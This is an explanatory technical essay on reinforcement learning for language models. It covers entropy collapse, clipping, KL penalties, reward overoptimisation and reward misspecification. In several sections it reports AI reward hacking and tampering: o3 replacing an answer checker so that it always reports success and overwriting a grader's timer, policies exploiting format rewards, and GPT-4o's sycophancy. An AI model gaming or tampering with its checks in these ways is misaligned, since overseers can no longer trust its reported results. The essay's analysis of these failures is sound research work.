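A run can also fail because the policy becomes too predictable. Entropy, the average of −ln(probability) over a policy's choices, measures how varied those choices are. For two tokens, it is 0.69 when each has a probability of 0.5, but 0.06 when the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01. In entropy collapse, the policy concentrates on a few familiar answers and stops trying others. The rollouts in a group then tend to receive identical rewards, which produce no update under GRPO, so the run stalls.

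Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Euclidean Clipping*, blame clipping, which lets common tokens gain far more probability than rare ones. Their replacement, Riemannian Isometric Policy Optimization (RIPO), widens the permitted range for rare tokens and narrows it for common ones:

|ratio − 1| ≤ √(δ / old probability)

With δ = 0.02, the rules allow these increases in one batch:

| Rule | Token starting at 0.01 | Token starting at 0.8 |
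|---|---|---|
| PPO, upper limit 1.2 | 0.012 | 0.96 |
| Clip-higher, upper limit 1.28 | 0.0128 | 1.00 |
| RIPO | 0.024 | 0.93 |

Clip-higher barely raises the upper limit for rare tokens and removes it for common ones. Cai and colleagues report scores on AIME 2024 up to 60% higher than GRPO's in relative terms, but this is their most favourable figure, and the test has only 30 questions.

Clipping can't be the whole explanation for the loss of variety, though. A policy that maximises reward should concentrate on whatever earns the most, so some loss of variety is a sign that training is working. The loss becomes a problem when the policy settles before it has found better solutions. It also makes the effects of grader mistakes harder to undo. If a policy has settled on an exploit and attempts the task without it only once in 1,000 rollouts, fewer than 2% of groups of 16 rollouts will contain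 such an attempt, so training will have very few to reinforce even after a developer repairs the grader.

### Visible collapse and silent failure

When accuracy collapses, the developer loses computing time but knows that something is wrong and can return to an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the model). When a run is stable but its reward is faulty, the developer gets no such warning, and none of the remedies above checks whether the reward is right.

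The CPGD experiments include a case between the two. Versions of the policy gradient without clipping kept their probability ratios stable, but their answers shrank to trivial outputs, such as a lone marker that opens the reasoning section. These outputs earned the reward for correct formatting without solving anything. Liu and colleagues attribute this collapse to overly aggressive updates, and clipping prevented it while affecting only about 1% of ratios. But the collapse also depended on a format reward that accepted empty answers. Falling answer length revealed the problem in this case, but a policy that writes plausible solutions and exploits a weak test could leave every stability chart looking normal.

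These experiments provide little direct evidence about whether unstable updates damage earlier safety training. Melo and colleagues, Ma and colleagues and the others scored their models mainly on maths and other reasoning tasks. Those scores cannot show whether a model taught to refuse dangerous requests still refused them after an unstable stretch of training.

A collapse during RL may damage a model's habit of refusing harmful requests. In Melo and colleagues' experiments, collapses destroyed maths ability that the model had before RL, even though the reward was for maths. A habit of refusing has less protection in such a run, because maths problems never test it. But a model that has lost most of its abilities is unlikely to be released, or to be very dangerous if it is. Partial damage, where the model keeps its skills but loses some of its restraint, is more worrying, and a collapse in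 maths scores is not evidence of that.

A developer could release a partly damaged model by choosing the wrong checkpoint. Ma and colleagues report each run's best score, even if the run crashed later. This is reasonable for comparing algorithms, but a developer who chose a checkpoint for release this way might pick one from shortly before a collapse. Qi and colleagues found that the mismatch between engines was already growing by then, while accuracy still looked good. A direct test would compare how often checkpoints with equal rewards from a stable run and an unstable one refuse harmful requests or take unauthorised actions. The test should use the engine that will serve the model to users, since the training engine can give different probabilities for the same weights.

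## The penalty for drifting from a reference model, and its limits

RL training uses KL divergence in two ways that are easy to confuse. A trust region limits how far a single update moves the policy from the behaviour policy. A reference penalty penalizes the policy for its total drift from a reference model, which stays fixed for the whole run. In GRPO's objective, clipping is a rough substitute for the trust region, and the β term is the reference penalty.

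Small updates can still add up to a large drift. The 16 updates that took the calendar exploit from 1% of rollouts to 90% left the policy at a KL divergence of 3.8 from its starting point, about 24 times the sum of the divergences allowed for each update. For small changes, KL behaves like a squared distance, so 16 equal steps in one direction produce roughly 256 times the divergence of one step.

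The two limits also guard against different errors. A trust region keeps the old rollouts informative about the new policy. Developers add the reference penalty because the reward may be wrong, especially for answers unlike the ones people judged. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used it alongside PPO to train a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They wanted the penalty to keep the policy's answers varied and within the range where the reward model was valid. It also kept the text coherent when human judges rated only its style.

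Their runs with the same β sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference model, which made the runs hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore set a target KL divergence and adjusted β during training, raising it by up to 2% per step when the policy was too far from the reference model and lowering it when the policy was too close.

### Where the penalised objective leads

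For a single request, the RLHF objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · KL(π ‖ ref)

where ref(y) is the reference model's probability of answer y. The best policy has an exact formula:

π\*(y) = ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

To see why, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives r(y) = β · ln(π\*(y)/ref(y)) + β · ln Z. Put this into J(π). The reference probabilities cancel, leaving

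J(π) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and equals zero only when π is π\*, so π\* is the unique optimum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes this proof. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

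Suppose the reference model uses an exploit with probability 0.001, and the exploit earns a reward of 1 while everything else earns 0. The formula multiplies the exploit's odds by exp(1/β):

| β | Exploit's share at the optimum | KL from the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.001 |
| 0.2 | 13% | 0.5 |
| 0.145 | 50% | 2.8 |
| 0.1 | 96% | 6.4 |

Halving the penalty weight β from 0.2 to 0.1 can turn an occasional exploit into the model's normal behaviour. Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

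At the optimum, every answer has the same reward after subtracting the penalty for drift. With β = 0.1, the exploit scores 1 − 0.1 · ln(0.957/0.001) = 0.31. Every other answer scores 0 − 0.1 · ln(0.043/0.999), which is also 0.31, because those answers are less likely than they were under the reference model, so their penalty is negative and raises their score.

The penalty protects much better if honest work can also earn the reward. Suppose 20% of the reference model's answers are honest solutions that pass. The formula multiplies their probability by the same factor as the exploit's, so with β = 0.1 the exploit's final probability is only 0.5%. But this assumes that the policy can learn to write only honest answers that pass. If it cannot tell which attempts will succeed, honest work earns an average reward of 0.2, which is 0.8 less than the exploit earns, and the exploit's final probability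 is 75%. The penalty therefore protects least on tasks the model cannot yet do.

GRPO has a slightly different optimum from this one, because dividing by the standard deviation replaces the success rate p in the objective with 2 · arcsin(√p) but leaves the penalty unchanged. At β = 0.2, the reward therefore outweighs the penalty until the exploit's share is close to 100%, whereas under the ordinary objective the share would stop at 13%. Stopping it earlier would require a β of about 0.28. This calculation is for one decision and large groups, but it shows that a β chosen for one algorithm may not suit another.

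### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used the formula for π\* to avoid RL altogether. Solved for the reward, it says that any policy π is the optimum for a reward of β · ln(π(y)/ref(y)), plus a constant for each request. The standard model of human preferences depends only on the gap between two rewards, so the constant cancels:

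P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · [ln(π(A)/ref(A)) − ln(π(B)/ref(B))]))

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the policy so that this formula gives the recorded human choices a high probability. DPO needs neither a separate reward model nor rollouts during training.

Suppose β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of A and halved that of B. The formula then predicts that people prefer A 53% of the time. For the prediction to reach 73%, the ratio between the two probabilities would have to change by a factor of about 22,000. When A and B are whole answers, modest changes to the probabilities of many tokens can add up to a change that large.

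In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or exceeded PPO's answer quality in summarisation and single-turn dialogue. But DPO still optimises the same penalised objective, and its implied reward comes from the same limited set of human choices.

### How overoptimisation was measured

Overoptimisation means training past the point where a higher proxy reward still brings what the developer wants. Measuring it requires the true reward, and collecting human judgements throughout training is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true reward.

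The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then used PPO to train a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy. They also tried best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged. The policy generates n answers, and the method keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

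The proxy score kept rising in both cases, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. The gold scores fit these curves:

best-of-n: gold = d · (a − b · d)

RL: gold = d · (a − b · ln d)

Here a sets how quickly the gold score rises, and b sets how strongly further optimisation lowers it. For RL, setting the derivative to zero shows that the gold score peaks at ln d = a/b − 1. It returns to its starting value at ln d = a/b, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. For best-of-n, the gold score returns to its starting value when the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak.

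Gao and colleagues also tested the best-of-n curve's predictions. They chose its form from experiments with up to 1,000 answers per request (a KL divergence of about 6), and it still fitted when they went up to 60,000 answers (a KL divergence of about 10).

Larger proxy models had smaller values of b. More training data helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than the smaller one, and its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

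Most of these PPO runs had no reference penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, it changed how far runs moved along the curve of gold score against KL divergence, but not the curve itself. At a given KL divergence, the penalised policies had higher proxy scores but no higher gold scores, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

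PPO's own limit on each update also slowed the total drift from the reference model, and seemed to cause less overoptimisation than the explicit penalty did. The researchers could not explain why.

If the penalty only slows the model's drift, the developer still has to decide when to stop it. The proxy score doesn't show where actual quality peaks, so the developer has to choose β or the stopping point using a more trustworthy measure, such as fresh human judgements.

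### Why the gold score falls

Random errors in the proxy alone would not make the gold score fall. If the proxy equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting answers with high proxy scores still raises the average gold score, but by less than the proxy score rises. If the gold score and the noise have equal variance, the gold score rises by half as much as the proxy score on average.

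Gao and colleagues mainly blame answers that are unlike the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may learn to reward length. The policy can then write answers far longer than any that people compared, at lengths where adding more no longer makes an answer better.

One remedy is to collect new human comparisons as the policy changes and retrain the reward model on them. Ziegler and colleagues did this for summaries of online posts. People preferred the resulting policy 71% of the time over one whose reward model was trained only on the original model's samples. Collecting new comparisons made no clear difference on their simpler style tasks.

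The gold model that stood in for the truth was another GPT-3 reward model, so the experiments cannot show what happens when human judges are mistaken about what they want. Gao and colleagues also did not think their policies could deliberately manipulate a grader, and they warned that the curves might not hold for models that can.

### What later experiments confirm and revise

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimisation in RL methods such as PPO also fits DPO and related methods, with about half the error of a quadratic curve. The study used GPT-4's judgements to measure quality, which brings in GPT-4's biases. Correcting for answer length did not remove the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

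Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, filled a gap in the original study, which found no clean rule for the effect of training data. They prove a bound for a simplified setting in which true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ:

gain in true reward ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given request.

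The square root of K arises because shifting the average of a normal distribution by Δ produces a KL divergence of Δ²/(2σ²), so a limit of K allows a shift of at most σ · √(2K). The logarithm of M appears because the comparisons can cover at most 2M responses, and the expected maximum of m normal draws grows only with √(ln m). Once K exceeds the logarithm of M, raising K further does not increase the guaranteed benefit. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend increasing K with the logarithm of the amount of data.

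They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(ln M), this 500-fold increase in comparisons would raise it by 40%, and doubling them again would add less than 3%. The best gold scores closely fitted a straight line in √(ln M), with an R² of 0.97 to 0.99 for noiseless labels.

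The exact shape of the growth is less certain than the fact that it is slow. For the smallest proxy, ln M fitted almost as well as √(ln M) without noise, and marginally better with noise. Growth proportional to M or √M fitted much worse.

Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n sampling and a method that approximates the optimum derived above by reweighting 8,192 sampled answers by exp(r/β). They did not train any policies with RL. Their theory also explains the ceiling on the gold score better than it explains the fall. In the proof that the bound is attainable, the proxy is the expected true reward given the comparisons, and optimising such a proxy cannot reduce the true reward on average. The fall that Gao and colleagues saw requires a reward model with worse errors than this proxy has.

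### When almost no drift is enough

A reference penalty is useful only if large errors in the reward require a large departure from the reference model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this condition can fail. The paper defines the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an answer and X is the error.

The result depends on how quickly very large errors become rare. An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential, and light-tailed otherwise. If the reference model's errors are heavy-tailed, there are policies with arbitrarily high proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model.

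The proof builds such a policy. Choose a large threshold t, raise the total probability of answers with errors above t to c/t, and scale down all other answers slightly. Those answers contribute an average error of at least t · c/t = c. The KL divergence is approximately

(c/t) · ln[(c/t) / P(error above t)]

When the error has a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence shrinks to zero as t increases. The table gives the KL divergence needed to raise the average error by at least 10 in this way, for a heavy tail where P(error above t) = t⁻³ and a light tail where P(error above t) = e⁻ᵗ.

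| Threshold t | Heavy tail | Light tail |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the light tail, the KL divergence stays near 10 whatever the threshold, and no other way of choosing the policy could bring it below 7.6. With the heavy tail, the policy behaves like the reference model in 99,999 of 100,000 answers and gets its extra reward from the remaining one. If true value is light-tailed, a KL divergence this small barely changes its average, so the proxy reward can grow without limit while the gain in true value goes to zero.

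No choice of β prevents this. Under heavy tails, Z in the formula for π\* is infinite, so the penalised objective has no maximum.

The penalty works when errors are light-tailed and independent of true value. The factor exp(U/β) equals exp(V/β) · exp(X/β), and because X is independent of V, the factor exp(X/β) does not affect the distribution of V. Reducing β therefore raises the average true value just as it would with a perfect reward, and this average can grow without limit if V has no upper limit.

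Training may not find a harmful policy even if one exists. With t = 1,000,000 in the heavy-tailed example, the reference model produces a suitable answer once in 10¹⁸ attempts, so training would almost certainly never sample one. Kwa and colleagues say that the outcome depends on training dynamics, and that a bounded reward rules out the problem. Pass-or-fail rewards are bounded, but a bounded reward still allows ordinary hacking at a moderate KL divergence, as the exploit with a reward of 1 shows.

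### Tests of reward models, and the doubt about independence

Kwa and colleagues checked whether the scores from two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, had heavy tails. They used both models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 texts by a Llama chat model. The scores looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, except for Starling's scores for random tokens, which were ambiguous.

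Very rare answers seldom appear in random samples, so they also searched for high-scoring token sequences with a method designed to break chatbots' safeguards. The highest-scoring one they found was so improbable under the chat model that using it 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of about 13. Using it that often would raise average reward by less than 0.03, so an attacker or a policy would gain almost nothing this way.

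This is reassuring, but it covers only two reward models from a few years ago, and a search can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences. Rewards tied to quantities such as trading profits may well be heavy-tailed, because financial returns are.

The assumption of independence is harder to defend. If errors were both light-tailed and independent of true value, the gold score should not fall, yet it did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors and true value are related, but they acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the ones they tested.

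One of their examples shows how little the proxy's error needs to depend on the true value, V, for optimisation to stop helping. Let V follow a standard normal distribution, and let the proxy be exact except for answers with V between −1 and 1, where it adds mean-zero normal noise. Extremely high proxy scores then come almost entirely from these middling answers, since a lucky error is more common than an exceptional answer. However strict the selection becomes, the average true value stays below about 1, even though the proxy is unbiased at every level of quality and its errors are light-tailed.

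### Why reasoning models often train without it

Many recipes for reasoning models drop the penalty by setting β to zero. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues, 2026) does so by default in its maths experiments. Part of the reason is that these recipes check outputs against a known answer instead of scoring them with a learned reward model, which may become less accurate as the policy's writing moves away from the reference model. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory that the reference model would take up during training.

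The penalty also slows learning of anything the reference model rarely does. If nothing else earns a reward, a correct line of reasoning that starts with probability 0.001 can reach at most 13% at β = 0.2, the same limit as for the exploit. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) proposes weighting each token's penalty by the reference model's confidence, so the policy can explore more freely where that confidence is low. This worked better than the standard penalty in a narrow test, training models to add numbers.

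The penalty is even less suitable for long answers. A drift of 0.003 per token adds up to a KL divergence of 30 over 10,000 tokens. With β = 0.1, the penalty is 3, three times the reward for a correct answer. Switching entirely to an exploit with reference probability 0.001 adds at most ln(1,000) = 6.9 to the divergence, a penalty of at most 0.69. A β small enough to permit long reasoning therefore leaves almost no penalty on the exploit.

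There is little direct evidence about what models lose without the penalty. In a separate set of RLHF experiments, Çağatan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with and without the penalty, using either RLOO with clipping or CFPO, their replacement for clipping.

| | Average of six benchmarks | GSM8K (school maths) | IFEval (following instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 0.603 | 0.762 | 59.6 |
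| RLOO, with reference penalty | 0.531 | 0.813 | 47.0 |
| RLOO, without | 0.505 | 0.683 | 44.1 |
| CFPO, with reference penalty | 0.577 | 0.797 | 55.6 |
| CFPO, without | 0.572 | 0.789 | 54.2 |

With RLOO, removing the penalty reduced the average, but GSM8K alone accounted for more than four-fifths of the reduction. With CFPO, removing it made little difference. CFPO without the penalty kept more of the model's abilities than RLOO with it, so the update rule mattered more than the reference penalty in these tests. Çağatan and colleagues tested chat training on one model, so their results are only a rough guide to how much harm dropping the penalty would do in reasoning runs.

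Dropping the penalty also removes the only term in the objective that refers to the model's earlier behaviour, including any behaviour learned in safety training. But even a strong penalty preserves that behaviour only indirectly, because a training run on maths problems does not measure drift on requests for help with a weapon.

### Limiting the direction of change

A KL penalty limits only how far the policy moves. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead restrict the direction in which the parameters move, in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*.

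They first trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems, with and without a loophole in the prompts that let it earn reward without solving the problems. For each weight matrix, they found the main direction of change since the start of training and compared it at steps 20 and 80. In the clean run, the similarity averaged about 0.8, where 1 means an identical direction. In the run with hacking, it was about 0.2 lower, and in some layers it fell below 0.1.

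Trusted-direction projection begins with brief supervised training on clean data. A singular value decomposition then splits the resulting change in each weight matrix into directions ranked by size, and the method keeps only the largest one, five or ten. During RL, it projects every gradient onto these directions and discards the rest of the gradient.

The table gives the true reward, which Deng and colleagues measured on problems without the loophole.

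| Method | Peak | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularisation | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Projection, 1 direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Projection, 5 directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Projection, 10 directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

An epoch is one pass through the 24,379 training problems. Gradient regularisation and sharpness-aware minimisation, existing methods that favour solutions less sensitive to small parameter changes, delayed the collapse only slightly.

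All the runs had a reference penalty with β = 0.001, but under ordinary RL the proxy reward still reached about 0.9 within roughly 50 steps. The penalty did not help because, by the formula for π\*, a reward of 1 adds 1/0.001 = 1,000 to an exploit's log-odds, enough to overcome any realistic starting probability. The experiment therefore does not test whether a much larger β would have prevented the hacking.

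Deng and colleagues claim to delay hacking. Projection onto one direction prevented it for the full 400 steps, but with five or ten directions the policy began hacking at about step 200. If their stated batch size counts individual rollouts, two epochs come to about 190 steps, so the table ends just before those two versions start hacking.

The projection also discards most of each gradient, which could slow the discovery of a loophole regardless of which directions it keeps. The study does not include a comparison with randomly chosen directions, which would show whether the clean data matters. Deng and colleagues tested one model and one type of loophole, and they describe their work as preliminary. The method also requires the developer to already have clean examples of the task, in which the loophole plays no part.

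## Turning what developers want into a reward

Penalties and limits on updates can slow the damage from a faulty reward, but they don't fix the reward. Wang and colleagues define reward misspecification as any failure of the proxy reward to rank outcomes as the developer would. The calendar reward is misspecified in this sense, because a special case for 1900 earns as much as the general leap-year rule.

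A reward can rank outcomes correctly and still train the wrong behaviour, because RL maximises average reward. Suppose a developer values a complete fix at 10, a partial fix at 9 and a broken program at 0, but the reward function assigns them 10, 1 and 0. A policy that fixes the program completely half the time and breaks it the other half gets an average reward of 5, while one that always delivers a partial fix gets 1. RL therefore favours the first policy, although the developer would value the first at 5 and the second at 9.

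### Hacking, tampering and misgeneralisation

The standard example of reward hacking comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people would say the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed the score would reflect racing ability and included the game in an internal benchmark.

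The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored 20% more than human players on average, and more than it could have earned by completing the course normally.

*Specification Gaming* (DeepMind, 2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward, which is given for steps on the way to a goal. Shaping leaves the best policy unchanged if it is potential-based, meaning that each position has a value and the agent's reward for moving is the change in value. Under such shaping, a boat that circles back to where it started gains nothing overall (ignoring discounting), because it loses on one part of the loop what it gained on the other. With a fixed reward per target, the boat can gain by circling.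 However, OpenAI's account mentions no separate reward for finishing, so the targets may have been the whole reward rather than shaping.

In reward tampering, by contrast, the agent changes the scoring process. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) count both altering the reward function and corrupting its inputs as tampering, but not gaming a reward function that still works as written. By this definition, overwriting the calendar tests is tampering, but adding a special case for 1900 is not.

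*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes a case of tampering. OpenAI's o3 had to write code that solves programming problems. It wrote a function that always returned a minimal program, and replaced the function that checks answers with one that always reports success. The first replacement failed for a technical reason, so o3 corrected it, and the measured accuracy was then always 1.0. In another task that rewarded fast code, some of o3's hacks overwrote the grader's timer. These tests used a finished model, so they show what it could do but not how training produced the behaviour.

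Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the reward is correct. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used PPO to train agents on CoinRun, a platform game whose only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still avoided enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Reaching the coin would have earned the reward wherever it was, but in the training levels "go right" and "get the coin" earned the same reward, so the agents could not learn from it which goal was intended.

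Counting coins can hide this failure. The agent in *CoinRun* (2023) collected the coin in 59.13% of test levels, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%, so the trained agent probably ran into most of its coins by accident. The remedy is to vary the training levels more. Langosco and colleagues greatly improved the results by placing the coin at random in just 2% of levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), the agent learned to find coins anywhere after training with them spread over the last fifth of each level.

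Wang and colleagues treat the three terms as closely related names for one problem, but the faults need different fixes. A developer can tell them apart by rescoring the unwanted behaviour with an unmodified copy of the grader.

| Fault | Test case | Score from an untouched grader | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Boat circling for points | High | Change the reward |
| Reward tampering | o3 replacing the answer checker | Low | Protect the grader |
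| Goal misgeneralisation | Agent running past the coin | Low | Vary the training tasks |

### Rewards learned from choices

To predict human choices from the gap between two scores, RLHF uses the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the average of −ln P over the recorded choices, where P is the predicted probability of the choice the person made.

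The resulting score measures how often people pick one answer over another, on the assumption that all answers fit on a single scale. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, the model must predict that they prefer A to C 88% of the time. Real choices can break this rule. If two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C and two-thirds prefer C to A, the model's best fit gives all three the same score.

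The model also does not record which raters disagree. Suppose 60% of raters always prefer a cheerful answer and 40% always prefer a blunt one. The reward model learns a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405, exactly as it would if every rater chose the cheerful answer 60% of the time. A policy that starts at 50:50 and reaches the optimum of the RLHF objective with β = 0.1 then gives the cheerful answer 98% of the time, including to the 40% who prefer a blunt one.

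Policies exploit whatever raters tended to like. Wang and colleagues give an authoritative tone and tidy formatting as examples. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a single score also ignores the uncertainty in human preferences, so the policy can move towards answers for which the reward model is confident but wrong. A score of 5 has the same effect on the policy gradient whether it is based on thousands of similar comparisons or none.

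### Tests and answer checks

A unit test checks whether a program gives the expected result on particular inputs, and an answer check compares a final answer with a known one. Neither evaluates how the model reached its output, so a model that guesses correctly and then invents a justification gets the same reward as one that reasons its way to the answer.

Tests can pass wrong solutions (false positives) and fail correct ones (false negatives). *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) cites studies that found both errors in common coding evaluations, as well as a gap between test results and what users intend.

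False negatives get less attention but can be just as damaging. The Qwen Team at Alibaba, in *The Verification Horizon* (2026), found task descriptions that referred to private Slack discussions and tests that required a typo in the program's output. Suppose only one of four attempts passes such a test, because it copies the typo from the visible tests, while a careful fix fails because it spells the word correctly. If passing earns a reward of 1 and failing earns 0, subtracting the group average gives the attempt that copied the typo an advantage of +0.75 and the careful fix −0.25.

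The team built a judge, an AI agent that explores each task's code and tests, to filter out such tasks. RL on the filtered tasks improved scores on two of three benchmarks and left the third about the same. Tasks that the model never solved were much more likely to be faulty than tasks it usually solved. A developer who gives unsolved tasks extra weight on the assumption that they are merely hard may therefore be favoring tasks with broken graders.

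### Rubrics scored by a model

A rubric breaks a judgement that can't be unit-tested, such as whether a web page looks good, into a checklist that a model can score. The Qwen Team's rubrics for web pages averaged 26 items, covering function, content, appearance, layout, ease of use and technical quality.

The team compared its judges with human evaluations of eight models on 671 tasks. The judges ranked the models much as people did, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.91, but agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of 15,698 individual comparisons. If a tie counts as a third result, random guessing would agree with people about 33% of the time. RL depends on comparisons between individual answers to the same request, so a judge can be good enough to rank models and still be a poor reward.

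What a reward leaves out depends on what the judge can see. Judges that saw only source code and fixed screenshots could not tell whether a menu opened or a form worked. During RL, models learned to raise their scores by writing ever longer styling and script code.

In the team's alternative, a planning model writes a list of clicks and other actions, a program carries them out on the page in a real browser, and the judge scores recordings of what happened. Using this score as the RL reward gave higher test scores and kept output length stable. The judge still receives the source code, so padding could in principle influence its scores.

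### Weighted sums and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

Developers who want several things at once often add up their scores:

total reward = w₁ · r₁ + w₂ · r₂ + …

The weights determine how much each quality counts toward the total reward, and the policy will give up some of one quality whenever doing so raises that total. Suppose a quality score gives a candid answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while a prediction of user approval gives them 0.5 and 0.9. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the candid answer gets the higher reward, 0.85 to 0.69. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the flattering answer does, 0.78 to 0.70, although neither grader has changed.

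Even a reward term with a tiny weight can matter. If all 16 answers in a group get the same quality score, only the other terms distinguish them. GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, so a style bonus with a weight of 0.01 produces advantages as large as a weight of 1 would. Such bonuses have more influence on the policy as it gets better at the main task.

In April 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, after changing its mix of rewards. The update began rolling out on 24 April and reached everyone on 25 April. It made the model sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as tailoring answers to win approval without making them better. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.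 OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began a full rollback the next day.

OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The fuller account on 2 May said the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and notes that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

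This is consistent with how weighted sums work, but OpenAI calls it an early assessment. OpenAI gives no weights and does not report retraining the model without the new signal, so outsiders can't tell how much that signal contributed.

By OpenAI's account, its standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no test required for launch measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update based on the user results. Those results drew partly on thumbs-up ratings, and a model rewarded for thumbs-up would be expected to do well on them, so the trial was a poor check on the new reward. The expert testers' impressions were more independent of that reward. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over concerns about behaviour even when the metrics look good.

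### A reward for nerdiness

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, and "gremlin" 52% more often. Their use rose again with GPT-5.4. OpenAI then noticed that the words were concentrated in answers to users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. Those answers made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the uses of "goblin", about 78 times the rate in other answers.

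The instructions for the Nerdy personality asked for playful language, which could explain some of the difference. OpenAI therefore compared training outputs for the same tasks with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored outputs with either word higher.

That reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, yet mentions grew by nearly the same proportion without them. The policy gradient can produce this pattern because the model uses the same parameters in every context. An update that raises a rare word's log-odds by the same amount everywhere multiplies its probability by about the same factor, whether the probability started at 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000.

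The habit spread through later training data. Developers reuse model outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, so a word that RL has made more common can enter the examples and become more common still. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 had, even though OpenAI never released it with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI instructed Codex, its coding agent, not to mention them unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant", as Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports.

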